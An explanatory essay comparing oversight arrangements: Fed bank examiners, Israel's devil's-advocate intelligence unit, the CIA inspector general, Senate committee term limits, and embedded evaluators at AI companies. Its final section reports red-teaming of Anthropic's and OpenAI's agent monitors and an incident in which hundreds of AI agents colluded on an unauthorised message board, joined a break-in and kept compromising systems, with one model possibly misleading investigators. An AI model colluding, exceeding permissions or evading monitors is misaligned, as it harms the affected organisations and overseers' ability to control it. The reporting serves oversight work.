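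Pressure from managers can be hard to separate from pressure from the bank, because a manager may restrain an examiner to avoid upsetting the bank. Beim testified that examiners have three reasons to be gentle. They care how their superiors treat them, they may hope for a better-paid job at a bank, and they need bankers' help to understand complicated businesses. Only the last two reasons involve the bank, and most of the usual remedies address those.

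Senator Jack Reed argued at the hearing that the problem began with how the New York Fed chose its president. Dudley answered that the directors who represented banks had no vote, and that the Fed's governors in Washington had to approve the choice. Reed pointed out that banks elected some of the directors who did vote. Banks therefore have some indirect influence over the person at the top of an examiner's chain of command, but this isn't evidence that they used it in Segarra's case.

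### Moving examiners after three to five years

Dudley told the senators that the New York Fed "continue[d]" to require examiners to move to another institution after three to five years. His wording suggests that the rule was not new. If so, it had not prevented the deference that Beim found in 2009. A limit of several years would also come too late to prevent the capture that the supervisor saw set in within three weeks.

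Rotation also does less to relieve pressure from an examiner's own superiors. Examiners who move from Goldman to another bank keep the same employer and often the same superiors. Supervision staff stayed at the New York Fed for more than nine years on average. In the earlier extension of Tirole's model, rotation shortens T, the time left together, for the examiner and the bank, but it may not do so for the examiner and the manager who can block a finding.

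Segarra's case fits the idea that newcomers speak more freely, since she had been in the job for only months after years of working elsewhere. But one examiner is not much evidence, and her temperament may have mattered more than being new.

### When a different agency examines the same bank

A much larger body of evidence comes from state-chartered banks. Each has two supervisors: a state banking department and a federal agency, either the Fed or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After a 1994 law, the two began taking turns examining healthy banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size.

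This schedule let Agarwal and colleagues compare supervisors fairly because it set which one examined a bank next, regardless of the bank's condition. A bank can choose its charter partly because it expects a friendlier supervisor, so a simple comparison would confuse differences in supervisors' habits with differences in the banks they oversee. The economists compared ratings of the same banks from 1996 to 2010, on a scale from 1 (best) to 5.

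| Change in rating | Made by federal supervisors | Made by state supervisors |
|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| All upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal supervisors made about 1.6 times as many downgrades as state supervisors ("almost twice" in the paper's wording). The Fed was stricter than the FDIC. Of the downgrades at the banks each agency shared with the states, the Fed made 73% and the FDIC made 60%. Most examinations left the rating unchanged. After a bank's first federal examination, downgrades outnumbered upgrades by about 7 per 100 banks, and after the next state examination, upgrades outnumbered downgrades by about 5 per 100.

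The gap was widest for the score for a bank's management, which depends most on the examiner's judgment. After federal examinations, banks also reported more bad loans, lower profits and more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses.

The evidence suggests that federal supervisors' strictness was warranted rather than needless fault-finding. States whose supervisors were more lenient than the federal ones had more bank failures, and banks with a wider gap between their two supervisors' ratings were more likely to get into severe trouble later.

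Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was higher, which suggests they worried about the effect on the local economy. Departments with less money and fewer skilled staff were also more lenient. The data did not support the idea that state supervisors were trying to get jobs at banks.

The study tests the effect of changing which agency examines a bank. When the Fed takes over from a state department, the bank gets an examiner with a different employer, budget, boss and political audience, all of which stay the same when the New York Fed replaces one examiner at Goldman with another. The results therefore support getting a second agency's opinion, but provide little evidence about whether a new examiner from the same agency would be tougher.

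Alternating supervisors may also weaken oversight. Before the 1994 law, both supervisors examined many banks in every cycle, and Agarwal and colleagues found that supervision was considerably stricter then. Alternation spared banks a second examination, but it left the more lenient supervisor in sole charge half the time.

### Waiting a year before joining the bank

The American cooling-off rule for examiners grew out of a scandal at Riggs Bank in Washington, which had helped the former Chilean dictator Augusto Pinochet hide money. The government's lead examiner at Riggs retired in 2002 and went to work for the bank. Senate investigators reported in 2004 that, while still an examiner, he had advised against formal action over the bank's weak controls against money laundering. Congress passed the rule later that year.

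For one year after leaving their agency, senior examiners are barred by U.S. law from taking pay from a bank they supervised, though the head of the agency can waive the ban. By 2014, the New York Fed also barred former supervision staff from discussing business with it for a year. When an examiner left for a bank they had been supervising, colleagues reviewed the examiner's past work for bias.

Beim thought the law missed the main problem, because very few examiners join the bank they were examining. They belong to a community of bankers and regulators, and any bank in it might hire them. Silva later took a job at GE Capital, which he had not supervised. Beim argued that the prospect of such an offer was bound to affect anyone's behaviour, though he did not accuse Silva of softening his work to get the job. Beim proposed barring former regulators from working at any bank for three years.

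Norbert Michel of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the same hearing that a long ban would force regulators to pay much more to attract capable people, who might then care mainly about keeping a job for life. Beim proposed better training and pay linked to performance. But as long as examiners' managers judged that performance, such pay could give them another way to discourage unwelcome findings.

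There is little evidence for a three-year ban. Agarwal and colleagues did not find that future jobs explained state supervisors' leniency, although the banks they studied were smaller than Goldman and had less money to offer. The case for extending the ban to more people is stronger. In 2014 the one-year ban did not apply to junior examiners, and Dudley agreed that this should be reconsidered. In 2016 the Fed extended the ban to more of the senior staff on examination teams.

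A cooling-off period also doesn't address former examiners' friendships with colleagues who stay at the regulator. The day before the hearing, news broke that a former New York Fed examiner, then working at Goldman, had obtained confidential information from an old colleague. Criminal penalties and document controls suit that problem better than a longer cooling-off period. None of these rules would have helped Segarra, whose dispute was with her own managers.

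### Moving examiners out of the bank

After Beim's report, the New York Fed required examination teams to spend more time at its headquarters. Examiners who see less of the bankers may find it easier to criticise them, but may also hear less from them. According to a Bloomberg News headline, a plan to keep banks from winning over their regulators ended under the first Trump administration.

Economists have measured the effects of distance between regulators and banks by studying the closure of regulators' local offices. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela (2021), in *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage*, used old internal telephone directories to trace the field offices of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, from 1984 to 2014. The agency tended to merge a small office into a larger neighbour when banking declined near the larger one, so the closures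 were not simply a response to trouble at the banks the small office supervised.

After a closure, those banks took more risk than others in the same metropolitan area. Their ratio of capital to assets fell by an additional 3.7%, according to the economists' summary, *Does Local Supervision Affect Banks' Risk Taking?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017). A ratio of 9%, for example, would fall to about 8.7%. The banks paid the money out to shareholders rather than losing it on bad loans, raising dividends by 10% more than unaffected banks did. More of them failed two to three years later.

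The effects were larger where a closure lengthened the drive between bank and supervisor. This supports the economists' explanation that nearby examiners learn things that aren't in financial statements. The economists concluded that the benefits of local supervision outweighed the risk of capture.

Lim, Hagendorff and Armitage reached a similar result in *The Effects of Regulatory Office Closures on Bank Behavior*. Banks that lost their local regulatory office lent more and took more risk, and they had larger loan losses and more failures in the crisis of 2008 and 2009. Nearby supervisors had made banks recognise losses sooner, restricted large payouts, and given advice that improved returns for the risk taken.

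These studies are good evidence against assuming that distance makes supervision stronger, but they do not directly test the effect of stationing examiners inside a bank. Examiners in a field office already worked outside the banks they supervised, and a closure could make their drive much longer. A team that moved from Goldman's building to the New York Fed, in the same part of Manhattan, would lose less information. It would also be closer to its superiors, which would not help someone in Segarra's position. A team could split the week between the two places, but I know of no study that has compared such arrangements.

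### Deciding by committee

By 2014 the Fed was making its most important decisions about large banks through a national committee, on which the New York Fed had three of 16 seats. The Operating Committee that rejected Segarra's finding was part of this system. Dudley argued that the system guarded against capture because no single person or Reserve Bank could make the final decision, and because members could compare banks.

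Comparing Goldman with Morgan Stanley can help a committee notice what is missing at Goldman, whereas an examiner who has seen only Goldman may accept its habits as normal. But Segarra had made the same comparison, and the committee still ruled against her. If her managers supplied the summary of the dispute, the committee may have been judging their version of it.

Beim doubted that committees would help much. He said the New York Fed needed "more independent thinkers", not more vetting. Robert Hockett, a Cornell law professor who had worked there, suggested a department of contrarians whose head would rank with the other senior officials, so that colleagues could not treat its members as "lovable eccentrics". Hockett had seen no capture himself, but he had not worked in bank supervision, and friends at the Fed had told him stories like Segarra's.

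Good advice from a group of experts can also go unused because a regulator lacks staff. In 2009 a team from across the Fed recommended a full examination of the JPMorgan unit that lost about $6 billion in the 2012 "London Whale" trading scandal. The New York Fed did not do the examination. Dudley said that it had too few people for everything it was doing during the crisis, and that another regulator was mainly responsible for the unit.

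A committee would be a better safeguard if every member received the examiner's own written finding and evidence and could question the examiner. The committee should also record why it rejected a finding. Managers could still argue that the examiner was wrong, but they would have to do so in front of someone who knew the documents.

The day before the hearing, the Fed announced two reviews of whether examiners' information and dissenting views were reaching senior officials. Warren asked Dudley to invite Beim back to check whether the New York Fed had followed his recommendations. Beim was willing, but Dudley said only that he would think about it.

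### Changes to supervision in 2025 and 2026

Michelle Bowman became the Fed's vice chair for supervision in June 2025 and has since changed much of this system. On 29 October 2025, the Fed sent its supervisors a memo telling them to focus on material financial risks and avoid "excessive attention to processes, procedures, and documentation" (Fortune, 2025). Banking trade groups praised the memo, and Bowman's predecessor criticised it. Smith and Cowley (2025) wrote that the memo significantly curtailed examiners' scrutiny of lenders.

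The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 gives Bowman's approach some support. The bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it collapsed, and a shorter list might have made the most dangerous problems harder to ignore. But the warnings may also have failed because supervisors were slow to enforce them, in which case issuing fewer would not help. In September 2026 Bowman said that early results from a new review of the failure supported her call for different reporting practices among supervisors (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report*).

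Under the 2025 memo, examiners would probably find it harder to turn a finding like Segarra's into a demand. A missing conflict-of-interest policy is a matter of procedure and documentation until a conflict causes a large loss, so an examiner would have to show before any such loss that the gap posed a material financial risk. A manager who disliked the finding could reject it by citing the memo.

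The memo also told Fed examiners to rely first on the work of the state or federal agency that supervises a company's bank, and to do their own examination only if this was "impossible" (American Banker's *Fed memo previews big changes to bank oversight*). This spares banks from answering the same questions twice. But when the other agency is a state department, the results of Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the Fed will often rely on the more lenient supervisor.

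Bowman also planned to cut the Fed's supervision and regulation division from nearly 500 authorised posts to about 350 by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Bowman Moves to Reduce Bank-Supervision Unit By About 30%* (2025). The division is in Washington, and the examiners inside banks work for the Reserve Banks, but the cut could leave fewer people to study their findings. In October 2026 Bowman announced that the Fed would reorganise supervision into five regions with one regional leader in charge, and raise the size threshold for tougher standards (Berry (2026), in *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*). Clearer responsibility could speed up decisions, but it could also give one person more power to stop a finding, which Dudley's committees were meant to prevent.

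The most serious allegation, reported by the Wall Street Journal in January 2026, is that supervisors sidelined some examiners or took them off the job after banks complained to Bowman. In February, Warren and five other senators asked her in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) whether she had ever removed an examiner because of a bank's complaint. A bank may have a fair complaint about an examiner who is careless or abusive, and the Journal's report does not show that these complaints were unfounded. The Fed could protect both banks and examiners by recording every complaint and having someone outside the examiner's chain of command investigate it before any examiner loses an assignment.

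## Inspectors and devil's advocates in intelligence agencies

Carmen Segarra's managers at the New York Fed could reject her finding on Goldman Sachs without telling anyone outside the Federal Reserve. Secrecy is stricter in an intelligence agency, where a rejected warning may stay classified for decades. Governments have tried several ways to keep secrecy from suppressing bad news. Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against its own assessments. The US Congress gave the CIA an inspector general whom the agency's director cannot dismiss, and the Senate limited how long its members could sit on the committee that oversees intelligence agencies.

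### The Israeli unit that argues the opposite

Egypt and Syria launched a surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. Israel's military intelligence directorate, Aman, had many signs that an attack was coming, but its leaders believed that Egypt would not go to war until it could neutralise the Israeli air force. After the war Aman created a small review department to challenge such beliefs. Israelis often call it Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

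*The Devil's Advocate* (Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza, 2023), a Hebrew-language history of the department, describes its best-known method. The writer reverses Aman's prevailing assessment and builds the fullest possible case for the reverse, leaving out any evidence against it and without needing to believe it. In the book's example, if Aman assessed that Hamas, the armed group that ruled Gaza, did not intend to start a round of fighting the next summer, the department would argue that it did. The book came out in the year of Hamas's attack, with an introduction by Aman's head.

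The department can also write a sincere second assessment, look for questions that nobody has asked, or list an argument's strong and weak points.

Formally, Aman's devil's advocate department had good access. Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of Aman's research division, wrote in a 2007 Brookings Institution paper that the department reported directly to Aman's head and sent its papers to the main decision-makers. Colonels led it, one rank below the brigadier general in charge of research. Tamir Hayman, who ran Aman from 2018 to 2021, made it a civilian body, according to *Intelligence Supervision*, a book review published by the Israeli think tank INSS. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the department had shrunk to one civilian and a few reservists.

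Sternberg and colleagues describe a dilemma that arises because the department depends on the analysts it criticises. A reviewer who gathers tips in corridors and publishes a critique without warning may shock people into reading it, but may then lose access to the analysts' discussions. A reviewer who works with the analysts and shows them drafts keeps that access, but the larger research staff may then shape the critique, and it becomes unpleasant to say anything harsh.

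Shlomo Kashi, a colonel who had served in the department, recalled that it was far better at analysis than at persuasion, and that opponents in discussions attacked its papers for resting on conjecture. INSS reports the book's finding that the department was most effective when Aman's head trusted the person running it, so it could lose that support when either of them was replaced.

The department has at least lasted. US intelligence agencies also tried devil's advocacy after the 1973 war. Marchio (2023), in *Analytical Tradecraft*, calls this effort largely unknown.

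### Four warnings in September 2023

On 21 and 26 September 2023 the department's head sent out notes arguing that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He made the same case in a speech at Aman's annual assessment session on the 26th, and again the next day at a weekly debate before Aman's head. He thought Hamas was reacting to Israel and Saudi Arabia moving towards normal relations and to the recovery of its rival, the Palestinian Authority. On 7 October Hamas attacked southern Israel, killing about 1,200 people and taking more than 200 hostages.

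This account comes from a letter he wrote that December, quoted in The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He had an obvious interest in showing he had warned people. But he gave exact dates and said the notes had gone to all decision-makers in the army and the government, which means many people could have contradicted him.

His account is hard to reconcile with *Between Two Failures*, a chapter in an army-published book. Its author, the expert Bar-Joseph, writes that only individuals in low ranks are known to have challenged the belief that Hamas was deterred. He also quotes the army's inquiry of February 2025, which blamed a research culture without "criticism, doubt and argument". This finding is compatible with the four warnings, because one official can present the opposite case four times in a week without starting an argument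 if nobody has to respond.

The department's method made its warnings easy to discount. Suppose, using invented numbers, that commanders put the chance of an attack at 2%. If the department writes an opposing paper whatever it believes, commanders learn nothing from the fact that it wrote one, and only the paper's arguments can change their estimate. If it instead writes only when it is worried, and this happens in 60% of cases where an attack is coming and 10% of cases where none is, a paper multiplies the odds of an attack by six. That raises the chance to about 11%, which could justify putting troops on alert.

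The department's head later described the warning as his own claim, but a reader who knew the department's usual method could have taken it for another exercise. Experiments on assigned and sincere dissent suggest that the difference matters. Analysts could avoid the confusion by stating in each note whether they believe the argument, and how strongly. Hanauer and Connell point out that US agencies attach percentages to their terms for likelihood, so "very likely" means roughly 80%. Israeli warnings before the attack ranged from bare observations to confident predictions of invasion, which made any one of them easier to dismiss as alarmist.

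The argument in the notes, as reported, was also based on regional politics and did not use the best evidence. Aman had obtained 2018 and 2022 versions of Hamas's plan for a mass attack, which Israelis called Jericho Wall. More junior people had noticed Hamas preparing for a similar attack.

| Who warned | Evidence | Who received the warning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of the review department | Changes in regional politics | Army and government leaders | No known change |
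| Officer in the Gaza Division's intelligence staff | Hamas's training resembled the plan | The division's intelligence chief | "Pompous" and "not serious" |
| Sergeant in signals intelligence | Hamas forces had practised the plan | Senior intelligence officers | "It sounds imaginary to me" |
| Soldiers watching the border | People studying the fence and digging near it | Their commanders | One commander threatened a court martial for talking "nonsense" |

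The people with the best evidence could not reach the army's leaders, and the person who could was making a different argument. Bar-Joseph reports that the Gaza Division's intelligence chief did not mention the large-attack scenario even when the army's chief of staff visited about a month before the war. As well as producing counterarguments, a review department could pass such warnings to the army's leaders if junior staff had the right to send it those their superiors had rejected.

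Such a right would help only if people dared to use it. *The Vanished Voice*, an article by Shapira, the former head of Aman's behavioural science staff, warns of the silencing of unusual opinions and aggression towards those who hold them.

The department's head did not foresee the scale of the attack either. A television headline that Hanauer and Connell cite quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts". Those would still have been a reason to strengthen the border, but they were a much smaller danger than the attack Hamas planned.

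Commanders also found innocent explanations for the signs they saw on the final night. An Aman investigation quoted by Israel Hayom (2026) found that officers interpreted Hamas's unusual behaviour as an alert for an exercise or an expected Israeli attack. At about 3:30 in the morning, three hours before the attack began, the chief of staff was briefed and ordered Aman to review its information without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request by a senior leader for an alternative analysis of Gaza.

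On this evidence, the department did dissent, but its readers discounted what it wrote. Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger staff would have persuaded those readers, though it might have let the department study the border reports itself.

Experts also disagree about what any devil's advocate could have achieved. Kuperwasser, in *The Perfect Storm*, blames a false picture of Hamas, the kind of error a devil's advocate is meant to challenge. Bar-Joseph emphasizes missing information more, since Aman never learned that Hamas had decided to carry out the plan. A devil's advocate could not have supplied that fact through better arguments, but might have led someone to look for it.

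Nobody has published an account of who read the two notes. The army investigated itself, with 238 investigators producing 77 reports, and critics objected that the chief of staff was in effect investigating his own conduct (Shoval, 2025, *The verdict is clear*). *New IDF probe reveals failures in five Oct. 7 investigations* (Bob) reports that a later review found the army had to redo five of its investigations. DW reported that the government had still not opened a national inquiry when the army disciplined several former commanders, including a former head of Aman, in late 2025. An outside inquiry with legal powers could ask each recipient whether they had read the notes and why they disagreed.

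Before the attack, Sternberg and colleagues asked whether Israel should move the department to the national level and give it a basis in law. The CIA's inspector general has had one since 1989.

### An inspector the CIA's director cannot dismiss

For decades the CIA's director chose the agency's inspector general and could remove him. Congress ended this after the Iran-contra affair, in which US officials secretly sold arms to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Congressional investigators thought that the CIA's own inspector had looked into the affair too weakly. The 1989 law set new rules:

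- The president appoints the inspector, and the Senate must approve the choice.
- Only the president can remove the inspector, and must give the reasons to the intelligence committees of Congress.
- The inspector works under the director's general supervision but also reports to those committees.
- The director can stop an investigation to protect vital national security interests, but must explain the decision to the committees within seven days.

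John Helgerson, who became inspector general in 2002, had already had a long career at the CIA. Within months, senior managers told his office that a prisoner had died in CIA custody and that interrogators had used unauthorised methods on another. Some employees separately told his staff that they feared the agency was violating human rights. The second channel worked here as Congress had intended.

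The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Special Review* (2004) described mock executions, threats with a handgun and a power drill, and excessive waterboarding, which simulates drowning. It also covered the death of a prisoner after four days of detention and brutal interrogation. It concluded that the effectiveness of particular techniques in producing information the CIA could not have got otherwise "cannot be so easily measured", although the programme's defenders said it saved lives.

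People with a stake in the review could influence it. A memo released by the CIA (2004) shows that the agency's medical staff commented on a draft in January, four months before the final version. Letting them comment was sensible because they could correct mistakes, but they could also press for softer wording.

The Justice Department, whose lawyers had approved the interrogation techniques, sent its comments after the review was final. Goldsmith, who headed the office that had given the legal advice, wrote in his *Memo to Helgerson* (2004) that the department had first had a chance to read the review only recently. On 2 July Helgerson (2004) replied that it "would not be practicable" to recall the review and work the comments into it, but he promised to attach the memo to any copies he sent out in future.

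This was a good way to handle the objection because later readers could see both the finding and the dispute, and Helgerson did not have to negotiate over the text. He also had readers outside the CIA director's control. Ten days after completing the review, he sent it to Brent Scowcroft, chair of the Intelligence Oversight Board, a White House panel. By November the board had also asked for the documents behind the review, as Helgerson (2004) noted in another letter.

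The finding therefore held, but it led to only partial action. The CIA suspended its harshest techniques in mid-2004, and the Justice Department then approved many of them again in new legal opinions. The agency went on using coercive methods until 2007, and President Obama banned them in January 2009. The review reached Congress in 2004, as the law requires, and the leaders of the intelligence committees could read it then, but most members did not see it until 2006.

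### The director's inquiry into the inspector

In 2007 Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, asked one of his advisers, Robert Deitz, to examine how Helgerson's office worked. CIA officers had complained that its investigators took too long and presumed them guilty.

Their complaints deserved an answer, because an investigation can hold up an officer's career for years, and an inspector with strong legal protection can be unfair for a long time before anyone stops it. But Deitz reported to Hayden, and Helgerson's office was still investigating Hayden's agency over its treatment of prisoners. Hayden could have sent the matter to a council of inspectors general from across government, which already existed to consider complaints about inspectors.

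In early 2008 Hayden announced that Helgerson had agreed to several changes, including an ombudsman, a quality-control officer and recordings of interviews. The recordings were probably an improvement, because they protect both the officer and the investigator. Helgerson stayed until he retired in 2009, and Hayden's inquiry did not overturn any of his findings. The inquiry's effect on later reports is harder to know. Investigators who expect the director's advisers to go through their files may become more careful, or they may drop a difficult line of inquiry.

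### Dismissals by the president

The 1989 law protects the CIA's inspector from the director but gives much less protection against the president. In 2019 Michael Atkinson, who held a similar post covering all the intelligence agencies, told Congress about a whistleblower's complaint concerning President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment. Trump dismissed Atkinson in April 2020, explaining only that he no longer had full confidence in him. By then Congress had already received the complaint and acted on it.

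In 2022 Congress tightened the rules for removing inspectors at federal departments. The president must now give Congress 30 days' notice before removing one, with detailed reasons specific to that inspector.

In January 2025, days into his second term, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at departments including Defense, State and Veterans Affairs. The White House sent them short emails citing "changing priorities" and gave Congress no notice. Eight of them sued. In September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes ruled that the dismissals had broken the law, but she did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could lawfully dismiss them again after 30 days.

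The ruling shows that a notice period gives an inspector little protection from a determined president. The president must give reasons, which may embarrass him, and Congress has a month to object, but the reasons don't have to be good. Presidents can also weaken oversight by leaving a post empty. The CIA had no Senate-confirmed inspector general from early 2015 until 2021.

Atkinson's old office had an acting head for most of 2025. In May 2025 an intelligence employee filed a complaint with the office about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. The acting head found that at least one allegation did not appear credible. The complaint did not reach congressional leaders until February 2026. Christopher Fox, whom the Senate confirmed as inspector general in October 2025, attributed the delay to the complaint's secrecy, a government shutdown and leadership changes. The employee's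 lawyer blamed Gabbard's office.

Fox's explanation may be correct, and the complaint may have had little substance. But Congress had to wait about eight months to judge that for itself, although the law sets deadlines of days and weeks for serious complaints of this kind. A long delay can do as much damage as a dismissal when an overseer's findings are urgent.

### Eight years on the Senate intelligence committee

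Inspectors' reports are of little use if the members of Congress who receive them do not want to know what the agencies are doing. Before 1976, a few senior senators supervised the CIA, and some of them asked very little. John Stennis, one of these senators, told the Senate in 1971 that protecting an intelligence agency meant having to "shut your eyes some and take what is coming". Congressional investigators later revealed that the agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to kill foreign leaders.

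The Senate responded in 1976 by creating a permanent intelligence committee, whose members could serve for no more than eight years. The limit was meant to stop senators from becoming the agencies' friends and defenders, and to spread knowledge of intelligence through the Senate.

Senators are less embedded than the other overseers here because they don't work for the CIA. But they get most of their information about the intelligence agencies from the agencies themselves, and they must deal with the same officials year after year, so it was reasonable to worry about capture.

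The same secrecy is the best argument against the limit. A senator on the agriculture committee can learn from farmers, journalists and academics, but much of what an intelligence committee handles is known only to people with clearances, so members have to learn on the job. If every senator served exactly eight years and the seats turned over evenly, the average member would have four years' experience and a quarter of the committee would have less than two. Officials could also wait for a persistent questioner's time on the committee to run out. Bank supervisors who rotate examiners face a similar trade-off, but an examiner usually takes years of banking knowledge to the next post, while a senator leaves the subject altogether.

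In its 2004 report, the 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight of intelligence "dysfunctional" and recommended that members of the intelligence committees serve "without set terms, thereby letting them accumulate expertise". The Senate abolished its committee's term limit that October, but the House of Representatives kept one for most members of its own committee.

The Commission gave a plausible argument but little evidence that the limit itself caused the failures it described. It also wanted the committees to control the agencies' budgets, or to merge into one joint committee. The Senate made the easier change, dropping the limit, but did not give its intelligence committee final say over those budgets. The committee's better-informed members therefore still had limited means of making an agency listen to them.

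Dianne Feinstein's career offers some evidence about what happened after the limit ended. She joined the committee in 2001, so the old limit would have forced her out in 2009, the year she became its chair. She later led a long investigation of CIA detention and interrogation. The summary the committee published in 2014 was much harsher than Helgerson's review and concluded that the techniques had not been effective. The committee would probably not have published it if the CIA had captured its chair.

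But in 2013 Feinstein had defended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records, which Ron Wyden strongly opposed. The two senators had joined the committee in the same year and reached opposite conclusions from much the same secret information. Their careers suggest that long service does not reliably lead to capture. They also show how much an investigation like Feinstein's depends on who chairs the committee.

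### From a finding to a consequence

Feinstein's investigation led to a dispute that tested the CIA's inspector general again. Her staff worked on computers provided by the CIA, with an area reserved for their own files. In 2014 David Buckley, Helgerson's successor, found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed that area or helped others do so. John Brennan, the CIA's director, apologised to the committee's leaders and appointed a board to consider discipline. The board, chaired by a former senator, disagreed with parts of Buckley's account and recommended no punishment because it judged that the rules had been unclear and the employees had acted reasonably.

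Helgerson had met the same obstacle in 2005. He recommended that the CIA set up a panel to consider whether senior officials, including former director George Tenet, should be held accountable for failures before the September 2001 attacks. Porter Goss, the director at the time, refused. The CIA published a summary of Helgerson's report in 2007, after Congress passed a law requiring it to.

Both Goss and Brennan's board may have been right on the merits. An inspector who could also impose punishments would be both prosecutor and judge, and CIA officers already complained that Helgerson's office was unfair. The 1989 law ensures only that someone outside the director's control can investigate, record a finding and send it to Congress. The director can still decline to act on it, and Congress can force action only if enough members care.

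A finding on record can still be very useful years later. Feinstein's staff could draw on Helgerson's review when they began their own investigation five years after he completed it. The Israeli department's warnings had no such protection, and the public learned of them because their author wrote a letter that reached a television channel. A law could have required Aman's head to answer each note in writing. The answers might have been wrong, but in September 2023 someone would have had to set out the evidence that Hamas intended to keep the peace.

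## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

The head of Israel's review department worked for the agency whose assessments he disputed. In 2026, AI companies began trying a different arrangement, in which evaluators employed by another organization check a company's work from inside it. The company's managers cannot dismiss them but can decline to invite them back.

### What evaluators can learn from the inside

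Most outside evaluators have tested AI models by sending them questions or tasks over the internet and studying the answers. This can show, for example, how skilled a model is at hacking, but not whether the company would notice if the model misbehaved while working on the company's own code. That depends on the company's monitoring software, the permissions it gives its AI agents, and whether anyone reads the alerts.

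*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research centre GovAI, recommends giving embedded evaluators the same access as employees who assess the same risks. If managers say a monitor covers every agent, an evaluator with that access can check by asking the engineer who runs the monitor and by testing it.

Working on the premises can also protect the company's secrets, because evaluators can use its laptops and leave their notes behind. Staff may confide in the evaluators as they do in other insiders, but may also censor themselves or move sensitive discussions to channels they know the evaluators cannot read.

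### One evaluator at Anthropic

METR, the non-profit whose technical contact at OpenAI later lost his job, carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026. Its researcher David Rein spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. METR (2026) reported that Anthropic gave him substantial access and made staff available to answer questions.

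Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic fixed one within a day and had fixed others by the time METR announced the results. None of the weaknesses seriously undermined the main claims in Anthropic's published report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. Rein expected the monitoring to catch at least some attacks by a badly misbehaving model within days or weeks, but not all. He also suspected that more basic weaknesses remained.

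Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and some METR staff received a redacted version. METR published a short notice in March and fuller findings in May. The quick repair is a good sign, but fixing a fault in a monitor is much easier for a company than delaying a model. Charnock and colleagues point out that METR's public account describes no formal procedure for handling a refusal by Anthropic to fix something.

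### Two visits to OpenAI

That summer OpenAI hosted two groups at overlapping times. From 21 July to 11 August, Rein and Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, tested OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that they had access to OpenAI's internal code and the monitors' settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They too found new weaknesses, which they described in a 61-page report for OpenAI's researchers and security staff. They published their account about ten weeks after the visit ended.

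The other group, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but they pointed out gaps in their early drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

The extra time improved the investigation. The three began with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected, and ended with about 1,300. They had assumed that a name in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it belonged to an agent. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

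Wijk and colleagues also set out what they could not do:

- OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June to 13 July. Agents had used unauthorised message boards since May, and they went on compromising OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- The agreed scope left out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked and whether its planned fixes would.
- The investigators could not question the main model involved. OpenAI said that it had cut off its own researchers too.
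- They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.
- The records were too long for three people to read, so they relied on AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

A company that sets the scope of an investigation can limit what the investigators find. The investigators answered all seven questions they had agreed with OpenAI, but could not say whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern of misbehaviour. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Blumenthal asked OpenAI whether it had restricted any information for the investigation (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The investigators called OpenAI's staff forthcoming, and OpenAI deserves some credit for letting outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way.

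### Writing about a host

OpenAI agreed to let the investigators describe the scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information from the public report. It also gave general feedback, and in response the investigators made corrections and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone. OpenAI allowed them to quote thirty passages of the agents' raw reasoning in the public report, while their private report quoted more than 100.

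The investigators kept a useful safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI had removed anything important without noting it in the text. They wrote that it had not, so readers could judge how much the redactions mattered without seeing the removed material.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis. The investigators disclosed in a footnote that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies. They also worried about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators in. These concerns "impacted judgment calls" as they drafted, edited and redacted the report, although they stood by its substantive claims.

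This admission is the clearest evidence so far that embedded evaluators feel the same pressure as other insiders. In terms of the extended version of Tirole's model, METR avoided favours but still faced the cost of strained relations, cT. The relevant time, T, was much longer than six days because METR hoped to keep working with OpenAI and its competitors for years. Sending different people on the next visit would not shorten T.

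### Promises in September, terms in November

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would have desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-level access.

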